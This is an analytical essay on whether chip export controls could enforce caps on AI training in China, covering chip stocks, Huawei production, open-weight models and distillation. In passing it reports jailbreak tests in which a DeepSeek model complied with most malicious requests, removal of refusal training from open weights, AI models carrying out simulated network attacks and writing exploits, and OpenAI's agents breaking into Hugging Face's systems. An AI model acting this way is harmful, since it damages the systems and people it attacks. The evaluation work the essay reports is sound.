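The 100,000 chips are less than 6% of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted inside China. The table shows how long they would need to match the training compute of some well-known models and to reach the caps proposed by MIRI and Anthony Aguirre. The DeepSeek figure comes from the 2.79 million chip-hours the company disclosed, assuming the same speed and utilisation. The totals for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are rough outside estimates.

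| Training run or cap | FLOP | Time on 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's cap | 10^24 | 7 hours |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 4 × 10^24 | 28 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 6 days |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 145 days |
| Aguirre's cap | 10^27 | 289 days |

MIRI's cap is far too low to enforce by denying China chips. To break Aguirre's higher cap, China would have to run a very large cluster on one job for most of a year. The same cluster would need almost eight years to reach 10^28 FLOP. A high cap might therefore hold against the chips China already has, unless China could link something like a million of them.

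China has at least one data centre of about the size needed to reach Aguirre's cap, Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and may have had 104,000 by the end of the year. At its August size, it could reach the cap in just under a year if all its buildings worked on one training run.

These assumptions could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, twice the 16-bit speed used here, so a lab that trained mostly in 8-bit arithmetic could get up to twice as much from each chip. But 40% utilisation may be too high for Chinese hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented.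 At 20% utilisation, all the times in the table would double.

### What five years would do to the stock

Chips fail, and owners retire old ones when newer models do the same work with less electricity. Meanwhile, researchers find ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer operations. If a fraction f of the stock drops out each year, and each remaining chip becomes g times as useful through better algorithms, then after t years the stock is worth

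(1 − f)^t × g^t

times what it is worth today. The next table gives the result after five years. The loss rates are illustrative, and so are the efficiency gains, except for the tenfold rate, which is the Institute for Progress's estimate.

| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Value after 5 years, losing 10% of chips a year | Value after 5 years, losing 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 |
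| 1.5 times | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 times | 143 | 41 |
| 10 times | 59,000 | 17,000 |

Better algorithms matter far more than breakages here. The stock can do less each year only if f is greater than 1 − 1/g. If efficiency triples each year, China would have to lose two thirds of its chips annually to keep the stock's capacity from growing. The bottom row implies that a single chip still working in 2031 could do what takes 100,000 today. That is hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt that efficiency can improve tenfold a year for five years.

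It is also hard to guess the loss rate under an embargo from how American companies treat their chips. An American cloud company scraps working chips because it can buy better ones. A Chinese company that couldn't buy replacements would keep its old chips running and strip broken servers for parts, and cheap electricity would reduce the expense of running them. Repairs are the main difficulty, especially for smuggled chips. ChinaTalk says it is still unclear how well engineers outside Nvidia can fix them, and its count doesn't subtract chips that have already burned out. But even if 30% of the remaining chips were lost each year, about 300,000 of the 1.8 million would be left after five years, enough for three clusters of the size used above.

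The efficiency gains may not continue if everyone else stops. Anthropic argues that better algorithms multiply computing power but can't substitute for it, because researchers need to run many experiments to find them. A country with a shrinking stock of chips would find fewer such algorithms. It could still adopt methods published elsewhere, so its old chips would be most dangerous under a limit that restricted chips but not research. They would be less dangerous under an agreement like MIRI's, which would also restrict research, though withholding chips couldn't force Chinese researchers to stop their work.

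Whether China's existing chips could break a limit also depends on what the limit forbids. Better algorithms don't help anyone reach 10^27 FLOP sooner, so if the limit is a fixed number of operations, the chips only become less able to exceed it as they age. But if governments keep lowering the limit to offset better algorithms, each reduction brings it closer to what the old chips can do.

### Could China put the chips to work on one model?

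Supporters of denial can reply that a country's total computing power is spread across many machines and can't be treated as one computer. Jensen Huang, whose company wants to sell more chips to China, has argued that China already has enough computing power for frontier AI because it can use more chips, asking, "AI is a parallel computing problem, isn't it?" ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* objects that a single total is a poor measure of the chips' quality. Linking many slow chips is possible, but they need more power and connections than fewer fast chips would, and they spend more time waiting for one another.

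The chips are also scattered. Quartz describes plans to put more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centres in western China, or about 3,000 in each. Together they might be enough for the run above, but they would not be in one place. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus Explained* reported in 2025 that some Chinese computing centres stood idle while leading labs complained of shortages. Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the American site that *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) calls the largest AI data centre in the world. That implies Colossus 2 has the capacity of more than a million H100s.

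Most of the chips China is using run models for customers. ChinaTalk estimates from the demand side that about 431,000 H100-equivalents do this and only 128,000 are set aside for training. All Chinese training takes about 298 million chip-hours a year. The 100-day run would use 240 million, about four fifths of that total, so Chinese labs would have to give up nearly all their other training.

These are good reasons to think China won't soon attempt such a run, but weaker reasons to think it couldn't. The Chinese government could order companies to pool their best chips, or divert some from chatbots and video apps, if it thought the result was worth the disruption. The demand-side estimate suggests there is room for this. If China really has 2.8 million H100-equivalents and its workloads need only 558,000, most of the chips are in reserve, in transit or waiting for installation. If there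 are no such idle chips, the stock is much smaller than 2.8 million. Supporters of denial therefore can't claim both that all the chips are in use and that the demand-side estimate confirms the total.

Developing a frontier model also takes much more computing power than the final training run. Developers first run many smaller experiments to choose the design and data, some of which fail. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used roughly half of them for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. That is more than eight times the size of the cluster in the calculation. This is a strong objection to the calculation if a Chinese lab is trying to reach new abilities first, but a lab that copies the leaders, as Chinese labs now do, needs far fewer experiments.

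### When the frontier stops moving

The last reply is that an old stock of chips falls behind however China uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computing power used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued while China's stock stayed the same, a 10% share would fall to 3% after one year and below 1% after two. Newer chips are also pulling ahead faster in running AI agents than in plain arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power overall grew 2.6-fold.

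This is a very good reply if the countries are racing. China could train a 2025-class model in 2028, but the United States would have a far better one by then. However, the reply assumes that the leaders keep adding chips and training larger models, which many of the proposed limits would prevent. If the leaders stop adding chips, China's share stops shrinking. If they also stop training larger models, each improvement in Chinese algorithms brings the models China can train on its existing chips closer to the level at which the leaders stopped.

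Suppose the leaders halt at a level of AI that takes ten times the computing power China's existing chips can put into one training run. If China loses 10% of its chips a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient each year, it closes the gap in a little over two years. If efficiency improves only 1.5-fold a year, because there are no new American models or methods to copy, closing the gap takes almost eight years. With the same slow progress and a loss of 30% of its chips a year, it takes more than 40 years, which is longer than the chips would last.

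Amodei's version of pacing fits this constraint because it ends when the lead runs out. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down safely, and none of them had a clear answer. The question is even harder for a halt, because the lead has to outlast the usefulness of the old chips, and how long they remain useful depends mostly on research that export controls don't cover.

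## How soon could China make enough chips of its own?

An embargo would stop imports, but China's own factories would keep adding to its stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together they have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will produce this year. The comparison with Nvidia matters in a race, but China's ability to break a cap on training depends on how many chips it has.

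A rough formula for a year's output, in H100-equivalents, is

wafers × good chips per wafer × relative performance.

Relative performance is a chip's speed as a fraction of an H100's. The formula leaves out memory, which is currently the scarcest chip component in China.

### Wafers and yield

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that can mass-produce 7-nanometre processors, the class that includes Huawei's AI chips, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand*. Its factories as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, so it has little spare capacity.

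Estimates of how many advanced wafers China makes differ about threefold. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) puts the number below 20,000 a month in February. A Wall Street Journal report relayed by 何 gives about 30,000 a month for 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC alone had capacity for 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and would reach 60,000 in 2026, and it calls these numbers conservative. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives 50,000 to 60,000 for everything at 22 nanometres and below, so 60,000 may be too high for the most advanced chips alone. Chinese chipmakers are aiming for 100,000 a month within a year or two and about half a million by 2030.

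Yield is the share of chips that work. Defects land roughly at random, so a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that lets 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone processors work would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips usable. Huawei seems to have designed around this problem by using smaller pieces of silicon. Its Ascend 910C of 2025 joined two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly from TSMC. The Ascend 950 series of 2026, which relies much more on SMIC, joins two pieces of about 400 square millimetres each.

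At the defect rate in the example, the chance that a 400-square-millimetre piece works is 0.7^(400/137), or about 35%. A wafer has room for about 140 such pieces, so about 50 would work, enough for 25 chips. If packaging ruins a fifth of those, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascends, 20 are left. The 950DT, the version better suited to training, has about half the speed of an H100. With the low and high wafer estimates, a year's output is

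20,000 × 12 × 20 × 0.5 = 2.4 million H100-equivalents, or

60,000 × 12 × 20 × 0.5 = 7.2 million.

Both are upper limits, because they assume that every advanced wafer goes to AI chips and none to Huawei's phones. The yield is also uncertain, because its starting value of 70% is assumed rather than measured.

### Memory

Huawei won't come near either figure in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of it in late 2024, before the American ban took effect, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI thinks about 510,000 of this year's 1.5 million Ascends use stockpiled or smuggled memory, 750,000 use a slower kind that Chinese firms can supply, and the remaining 240,000 or so use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

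Even 240,000 may be too many. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, had hoped to mass-produce HBM3, an older type of high-bandwidth memory, in the first half of 2026. In April it was still ordering materials only in sample quantities, according to ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*. In the autumn it was preparing limited production of the newer HBM3E, although only 20% to 30% of the chips worked, against about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Its decision to go ahead anyway suggests that Chinese designers badly need the memory. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* concluded in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume. XMC, a smaller firm, has been building a production line since early 2024 but has not confirmed that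 it has produced any.

Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 assumes that all this improves quickly. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT's capacity for high-bandwidth memory will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Huawei could then make about a million H100-equivalents a year without imported memory, using roughly two thirds of the Chinese supply. If Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers used the rest as efficiently, the national total would be about 1.5 million. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million, based on 18 times as many wafers for this memory as at the end of 2026. People familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind the leading manufacturers, according to ANI's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*, so I would treat the 2030 scenario as close to an upper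 limit.

### Slower chips, joined together

Huawei's best chip in 2026 has less than a sixth of the peak speed of Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI expects the gap to grow to about 17.5-fold in 2027 and thinks Huawei will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei lags mainly because SMIC, which lacks extreme ultraviolet machines, fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. Huawei still plans to double performance with each generation, mostly by putting more silicon into each package. It has moved up the launch of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027, and the 960PR is due to follow in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

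A chip's speed in use can also differ from its rated speed. DeepSeek researchers found the older 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips so that each can reach any other at full speed. Huawei plans to ship a system with 8,192 chips at the end of 2026 and one with 15,488 a year later. At that size, messages between distant chips share links that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows a training run.

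Huawei's software is a further handicap. Epoch AI puts CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, years behind. But Liao Heng, Huawei's chief semiconductor scientist, says CUDA matters less than it did two years ago (quoted in 田, *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？*). Huawei can probably catch up fastest in software, because Chinese labs that have to use its chips will find and report faults.

### When would home production pass a cap?

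At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^28 FLOP takes about 800,000 H100s for a year. If China could put a tenth of its chips on one run, it would need a stock equivalent to eight million H100s. The table starts from the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted inside China and adds a constant output each year. The output of 1.5 million a year is the 2028 estimate with Chinese memory. The two larger outputs are the limits set by wafer supply, which China could approach only if memory stopped being scarce.

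| Cap | Stock needed | At 1.5 million a year | At 2.4 million a year | At 7.2 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 800,000 | already passed | already passed | already passed |
| 10^28 FLOP | 8 million | 4 years | 2.6 years | 10 months |
| 10^29 FLOP | 80 million | 52 years | 33 years | 11 years |

China probably won't make 1.5 million chips a year before 2028, so on the memory-limited path it would pass the middle cap around 2031 or 2032. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, it would pass that cap during 2030. At 1.5 million chips a year and with no imports, China could pass 10^27 FLOP after about six months and 10^28 FLOP after a little over five years.

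The times in the bottom row are too short, because the table ignores chip failures. If a tenth of the chips fail each year, the stock levels off at ten times the annual output. That is below the 80 million cap in every column, so China could pass the cap only by raising its output further. Poor software would also slow China down. At 20% utilisation and 1.5 million chips a year, China would take more than nine years to reach the middle cap.

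Even a single company could probably reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to Inc. Russia. Together they would have about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s, enough to reach the cap in about a year if DeepSeek used them all for one training run. But 160,000 is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so DeepSeek may have to wait for them.

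### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

A Chinese extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine would remove the main limit on SMIC's chips. In *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, Jacobs relays anonymous sources' claim to Reuters that a prototype in Shenzhen, completed in early 2025, generates EUV light but has not made a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Huawei and the Chinese ministries didn't respond to requests for comment.

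More public evidence exists for a smaller project. In autumn 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a light source, one component of such a machine, at a trade fair in Shanghai. It claims the source produces more than 15 watts and has run continuously for over 100 hours. But it didn't switch the device on, and Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* says nobody can verify the running time. ASML was already using sources of about 250 watts in 2018 and 2019. World Journal's *打破壟斷？中國國產EUV光源樣機現身 但落實應用還早* reports that Langdao expects to need three to five years to mass-produce even a low-power version, and that it says it has trouble importing some key parts.

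A public exhibit shows that a Chinese company has built a light source, but not how well it works. The complete prototype is plausible but unconfirmed, and even its supporters don't claim that it can make chips. A first working chip in 2030 would still be far from mass production. Analysts cited by the Wall Street Journal think China needs at least ten years to match today's machines. Until then, Chinese output depends on older lithography machines and on Huawei's plan to stack two layers of circuits in its Ascend chips from 2030.

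### Which models have developers trained on Chinese chips?

Chinese companies run leading models on domestic chips, but there is much less evidence that they train them on those chips. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei supported it from the first day, but that doesn't establish that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascends. DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its R2 model on them, but it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site and went back to Nvidia.

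Inc. Russia reported in September 2026 that leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones mainly to run models. This fits the evidence that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on rented Nvidia chips. The delivery company Meituan makes the boldest claim to the contrary, saying it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, the main obstacle to training on Chinese chips is now how many there are, rather than whether they work.

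DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on domestic chips is a priority and that Huawei could begin delivering training chips in the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. A leading model trained entirely on those chips would be much stronger evidence of what Chinese chips can do than another model adapted to run on them.

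### Why does China order so few H200s?

The Straits Times reported that Bessent linked the scarce orders to China's attempt to build its "own chip stack", and said it was "probably many years behind". Trump, however, said that if the United States doesn't sell chips, "they'll make them themselves", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He added that he would accept selling China none.

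These statements are compatible because Bessent was talking about how good Chinese chips are, and Trump about whether China will make them. Liang thinks the gap is only two years and that manufacturing capacity is the real constraint from 2026 to 2028. Epoch AI's estimate of three to four years is between Liang's and Bessent's.

Low orders for the H200 could mean that Chinese companies don't want it, perhaps because domestic chips are good enough. Denying them the H200 would then have little effect on them. But it could also be that companies want the H200 and their government won't let them buy it, in which case Beijing is accepting slower AI development now to build up its own chip industry. We can't tell which is true from the order figures alone.

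Other evidence points mostly to policy. Nvidia had American licences and Chinese orders in March 2026, but the shipments stalled. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, citing the Financial Times, explains that Beijing had told companies to use Nvidia chips mainly in their operations abroad, while Washington required buyers to use them only in China. According to the Wall Street Journal report, Chinese regulators also privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia, and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called those who refused domestic chips traitors.

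Chinese demand for computing power is strong. Chinese companies rent and smuggle Nvidia chips, and Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60%. In a June Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, firms planned to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on local products over the next year, up from 30%, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. More than half would still go to foreign chips, which is hard to explain if companies already preferred domestic ones.

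### What could tighter controls delay?

More controls would delay the date only if they reduced the supply of whatever is scarcest. At the high wafer estimate, SMIC could lose more than three quarters of its advanced wafers before its output fell below what Chinese memory could support in 2028, and at the low estimate a little over a third. A control that halved the supply of memory would cut output from 1.5 million to 750,000 a year and lengthen the wait for the 10^28 cap from four years to eight.

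The proposed American ban on selling immersion lithography machines to China could affect both stages, since CXMT also works without extreme ultraviolet machines. It would mainly limit new factories, because the machines already installed would keep working. A Huawei-backed start-up has built a prototype of an advanced immersion machine, but analysts think it is still years from mass production. The controls on stacking tools also have gaps. According to Epoch AI, American rules cover the etching machines that Lam Research sells for stacking but not those of its Japanese rival Tokyo Electron, and they do not cover most bonding equipment. Closing these gaps would require help from Japan and several European countries.

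Much of the effect of the December 2024 ban on memory exports to China will reach chip output only in 2027, when the stockpile that Chinese firms built up beforehand is gone. Smuggling could weaken the effect further, but to match even ten times its domestic supply in 2028, Huawei would have to smuggle more than $40 billion worth of memory, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

ASML's finance chief argues that the proposed ban would push China to build its own tools, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. ASML has an interest in saying this because it would lose sales under the ban, and China is already building those tools. Tighter controls could make China spend more on them, but money alone may not speed up the work much, since the hardest parts, such as the mirrors and a light source that runs reliably at high power, took foreign suppliers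 many years to develop.

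## Do openly released models escape chip controls?

A chip embargo can keep outsiders from training advanced models, but they don't need to train a model that someone else has published. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek. If one of these companies gets enough chips to train a powerful model and then publishes it, people who couldn't have bought those chips can use the model.

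### Many chips to train, few to run

Alibaba published Qwen3-235B in July 2025. The model has 235 billion parameters and uses about 22 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which about 370 H100s could do in a year at 40% utilisation.

Running the model takes far fewer chips. They mainly need enough memory to hold the parameters, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, Qwen3-235B fills 235 gigabytes, so three H100s can just hold it. Storing each parameter in 4 bits halves the memory needed but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The table gives the minimum number of chips for this model, for Alibaba's newer Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion parameters, and for a model with a trillion parameters. In practice, an operator also needs some memory for the text the model is working on.

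| Parameters | H100s needed at 8 bits | H100s needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 235 billion | 3 | 2 |
| 397 billion | 5 | 3 |
| 1 trillion | 13 | 7 |

Someone with four H100s could run Qwen3-235B comfortably but would have needed more than 90 years to train it. A data centre with about 750 H100s, just below the threshold in the BIS rule of November 2026, could run more than 180 copies. The hardware needed to run a model at a given level of performance also falls over time. In August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for consumer graphics cards were matching frontier performance within a year.

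Chips still limit how much an outsider can do with a published model. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so Qwen3-235B needs about 4.4 × 10^10 per token. Suppose four H100s reach only 5% of their top speed because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. They would produce about 4,500 tokens a second, enough for 90 users at 50 tokens a second each. At that rate, serving a million users at once would take about 44,000 H100s. An embargo can therefore hold back a country that wants to run millions of copies, but it does little to stop a small group from running a few.

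The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model, but a developer that releases a model's weights loses those options once other people have copies. Users can also undo the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic cites American government tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for American models. This difference matters less than it seems for open-weight models, because a determined user could remove better safeguards too.

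Publishing models also helps defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hospitals and small companies can also run open models without sending their data to anyone. These benefits are one reason governments would find it hard to ban publication outright.

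### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. This test is lenient, because Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and the open model only had to come out ahead in 5% of the samples. The average lag would be six months if the open model had to have the higher score outright.

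By the stricter test, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind when it came out on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, above the 150.0 that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored in August 2025 but below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored in November 2025.

Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap, for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. American companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, and the index leaves out models without enough public results.

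*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight models with closed ones on a single dangerous ability, breaking into computer systems. It uses two kinds of test. The first had 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

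The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company network. The attack on one network had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks, and they contain no active defenders. In its 2025 tests, open models had been six to ten months behind.

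An attempt on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at the developers' own prices, compared with $85 for AISI's American comparison models. An attacker on a small budget might therefore prefer a cheaper model with older abilities.

Later tests mostly find somewhat longer lags. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind. Its September test of visual reasoning, based on photographs of furniture assembly, found a lag of about seven months. These tests measure different skills, so they don't show that the overall gap is growing.

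An open model can trail closed models by only a few months and still be much less capable than the best of them. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used there, while the best closed model at the time scored 60. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, the model set a record for open models but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

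Models behind the frontier can still do damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks from Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Denying the attacker chips would not have prevented this, but delivering the fixes faster might have.

### A lag of months and a limit of years

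Suppose a group of countries stops its developers for T months, while developers outside are L months behind and publish what they make. Like any rival moving at a fraction r of the usual frontier pace, they catch up after L ÷ r months, so the limit holds for its full term only if

r < L ÷ T.

If the lag is seven months and the limit lasts three years, outsiders would have to progress at less than a fifth of the usual pace (r below 0.19). If the lag is four months, they would have to progress at less than a ninth of it. A one-year limit is much easier to sustain, because with a seven-month lag outsiders could progress at up to 58% of the usual pace.

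When one outsider catches up and publishes its model's weights, every group the embargo was meant to restrain gets the model at the same time. Chip controls would therefore have to hold back the best-equipped developer willing to publish, not just the average Chinese company.

How much open models weaken a limit depends on the level of ability the limit is meant to prevent. MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP is already below the training compute of the main open models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly ten times the cap. A halt could prevent stronger successors, but it would leave V4-Pro and its copies in use. Anthony Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is about a hundred times the estimate for V4-Pro, so denying chips can still help enforce that limit, at least until someone trains and publishes a model near it.

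The open models of 2026 don't by themselves defeat the aim of preventing AI far beyond human ability. They are a much greater problem for rules on how people use AI, such as a ban on autonomous agents, because someone can break such a rule with a downloaded model and a few chips. They also matter for hacking and biological weapons, where a small group could do serious harm. AISI treats the lag in hacking ability as preparation time for defenders, and a few extra months may help them a lot even if chip controls can't provide years.

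### Copying American models

Distillation may be part of the reason Chinese models stay close to the frontier. To copy a stronger model this way, a developer needs only its answers to many questions, not its weights.

Just Security reports that Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned federal agencies in April about "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models.

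On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, released a joint advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies". MeriTalk reports that the agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

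The agencies accused the companies of violating American companies' terms of use by sending requests through "multiple pathways to gain unauthorized access", according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that they thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, but objected to the unauthorised access and the scale.

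China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) gives the full Chinese text with an unofficial translation. The ministry said the allegation of "industrial-scale" distillation had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". It called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, and said that American companies disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models in their own research reports. It also called the terms of use unfair because some exclude whole regions. It offered to discuss the risks of AI in the planned talks between the two governments, but threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

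The ministry had made a similar argument in July, after American officials accused Moonshot AI of copying American models to build Kimi K3. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry flatly denied the copying while arguing that both countries distil widely. Both statements could be true, but defending distillation as normal practice makes the denial less convincing. The American companies can see who uses their models, so they are well placed to detect copying, though they also gain commercially if Washington restricts their Chinese competitors.

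Even if the American account is right, distillation doesn't replace ordinary training. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so Alibaba's 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen3-235B implies about 36 trillion tokens. Ten billion copied tokens would be less than 0.03% of that. The copied tokens probably help late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason through problems or carry out long tasks and good examples are scarce. A lab that copies avoids much of the research needed to produce such examples, but it still needs chips for all the earlier training.

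### If American developers stop

If American developers stop training, Chinese labs will soon have no new American models to distil and will probably slow down. This supports the view that chip controls can replace China's agreement. It also means that Chinese labs' recent lag of four to seven months behind American ones is a poor guide to how fast they would advance alone.

If American developers keep developing models, even slowly, each one they release gives Chinese labs something new to copy. The developers could release models to fewer customers or check identities more strictly. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the American government's plan will frighten Chinese labs. A company that sells answers to millions of people will find it hard to stop competitors from getting some of those answers. Keeping the strongest models inside the company would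 work better, but the company would lose sales and outsiders would know less about what it had built.

If Chinese developers keep making progress and openly releasing their models after a halt, developers in third countries could build on those models. They wouldn't need to distil them, because they could download the weights and continue training from there. The halt would then slow Chinese labs by taking away the American models, but developers elsewhere could keep advancing with Chinese ones.

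### Will Chinese companies keep publishing?

China's official policy favours open release. In its September statement, the Commerce Ministry said China encourages "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", and that companies worldwide, including American ones, can use Chinese open models. Xi Jinping has presented China as a pioneer of an open-source AI community, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*. Neither suggests that Beijing plans to restrict publication.

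The signs of restriction in 2026 come from companies. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models proprietary. Alibaba fits this description, since Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's servers. But Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek openly released leading models in April 2026, and Z.ai was still doing so in the autumn. Anthropic's claim therefore looks too broad, at least for now.

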